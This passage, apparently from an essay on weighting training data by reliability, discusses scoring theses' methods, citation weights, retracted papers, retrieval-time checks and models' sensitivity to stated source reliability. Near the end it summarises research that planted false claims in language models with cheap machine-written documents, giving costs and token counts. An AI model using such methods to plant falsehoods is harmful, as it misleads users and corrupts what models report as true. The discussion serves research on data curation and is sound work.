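If the type of document is a poor guide to its quality, a developer could score the methods instead. The score could include sample size, which was a better guide than document type in the review of assistance dogs. It could also reflect whether the researchers used random assignment, registered their plan in advance, and measured behaviour rather than only intentions. A master's thesis with strong methods would then score higher than an article with weak ones.

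A developer might do this with little computing power by adapting Wettig and colleagues' method. They had a large model label 80,000 web pages and a smaller one label a million, then trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to copy the labels. But the classifier could take in only 8,192 tokens at a time, and the average Turkish thesis is about four times as long. Software that scores a thesis's methods would have to find the right chapter first, and would probably make mistakes on unusual theses. Using a single checklist for every field would also give whole disciplines low scores, because historians, ethnographers and legal scholars don't run randomised experiments.

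Somebody also has to decide how much each feature counts. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to give web text a reliability score from 0.1 to 1. They began with ratings from three services that assess news outlets:

base score = 0.40 × Media Bias/Fact Check + 0.35 × Ad Fontes Media + 0.25 × NewsGuard.

They say that the weights reflect each service's coverage and the rigour of its methods, but they don't show how they arrived at 0.40 or 0.25. To create examples of less reliable text, they damaged articles and reduced each one's score according to the kind of damage. Changing or deleting an article's figures multiplied its score by 0.50, and repeating 5% of its words multiplied it by 0.95. An article from an outlet rated 0.9 would therefore score 0.45 after a program had corrupted its numbers, the same as an unaltered article from an outlet rated 0.45, though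 few researchers would consider the two equally reliable.

The TRACE model's predictions explained 78% of the variation in these scores. This shows that a small model can reproduce a scale, but not that the scale measures reliability. The same would be true of a scale for theses, and its designers' opinions would then affect every answer the language model gave about a disputed field, without users being able to see them. A developer who tries this should at least publish the weights and show how the language model's answers change under other reasonable weights.

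Citation counts are easy to obtain and require no panel of judges, but they mostly favour well-known and older work. If a document's weight is 1 + log₁₀(1 + citations), an article with 1,000 citations gets about 4, a careful new replication with nine citations gets 2, and an uncited thesis gets 1. Almost all new work and most dissenting work starts with few citations, so any formula like this makes a model slower to reflect changes of view in a field. Dividing citations by years since publication would help newer articles, but it would not raise the weight of uncited theses.

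### Removing retracted papers

Removing retracted papers seems easiest to justify, because the journals have already made the judgement. A developer can match titles and identifiers against a public list before training begins, without having to assign weights to documents. Few documents are affected, so a mistake would do little harm.

Deleting retracted papers from the training text would achieve less than it seems to, because the articles and theses that cite them would remain and may repeat their claims more often than the papers did. The model would also be less likely to learn that a paper existed and that the journal withdrew it, which a user who asks about the paper needs to know. Deletion would also remove articles with errors but leave most theses with errors, because universities rarely retract theses.

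Keeping a retracted paper in the training data with a notice at the top won't work if models respond to the notice as they did to those in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. Rewording the claim looks more promising. In the bushfire experiment, a model trained on careful wording did not report arrests for arson. Software could find sentences that rely on a retracted paper and rewrite "the drug reduces mortality" as "a paper that the journal later retracted claimed that the drug reduces mortality". It would have to edit papers that cite the retracted one too. Because this would attribute to their authors words they didn't write, a developer would have to keep the edited text separate from the originals.

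### Correcting the answer instead

All of these schemes take effect when a developer trains a new model. Pretraining took more than 90% of the computing for Olmo 3, so testing different weights on the full model would be extremely expensive. But developers can change a search system's rules in an afternoon. The system can check a list of retractions each time it answers, rank a published article above its preprint, and show the user that a claim comes from a bachelor's thesis.

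The model still has to use that information properly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which models answered multiple-choice questions after reading someone else's prediction and a statement of how often the predictor was right. With four options, a predictor who is right 25% of the time is guessing and should have no influence, while one who is right 0% of the time rules out the option they pick. Yet versions of Gemma and Qwen moved substantially towards the predicted answer in both cases. A stated reliability of 1% even had more influence than one of 5%. Labelling a document "unreliable source" may therefore reduce its influence less than a system's designer expects, and it would be safer to leave the worst documents out of the prompt.

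Asking a model to rate its sources has also had little effect so far. Liu and colleagues' measure of conflicting evidence treats all documents alike, but they also tried having a model assess how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before it rewrote its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19. The trial was small and preliminary, and most of the questions have a right answer, so it is weak evidence of what such ratings could do for a dispute among researchers.

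Further training can change which claims a model treats as true without a new pretraining run. Slocum and colleagues needed about 20 million tokens of machine-written documents per claim, which cost roughly $80 to produce with one model and $16 with a cheaper one. The method worked at least as well on larger models. They used it to plant falsehoods, but a developer could use it to teach a model that experts disagree about the 2016 election, or that corrections rarely backfire. When models were trained only on these documents, the new claim sometimes appeared in answers to largely unrelated questions, though mixing in ordinary text reduced this.

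This approach is cheaper, more precise and easier to test than reweighting billions of documents. It also gives the developer more direct control over what a model says about a dispute, so the developer has good reason to publish the claims and the evidence for them. It only works on disputes the developer knows about. If one thesis in half a million contains the result that overturns a popular claim, nobody at the company is likely to write 40,000 documents about it. The model is most likely to learn that result if the thesis stays in the corpus and other people read it, repeat the experiment and write about what they find.
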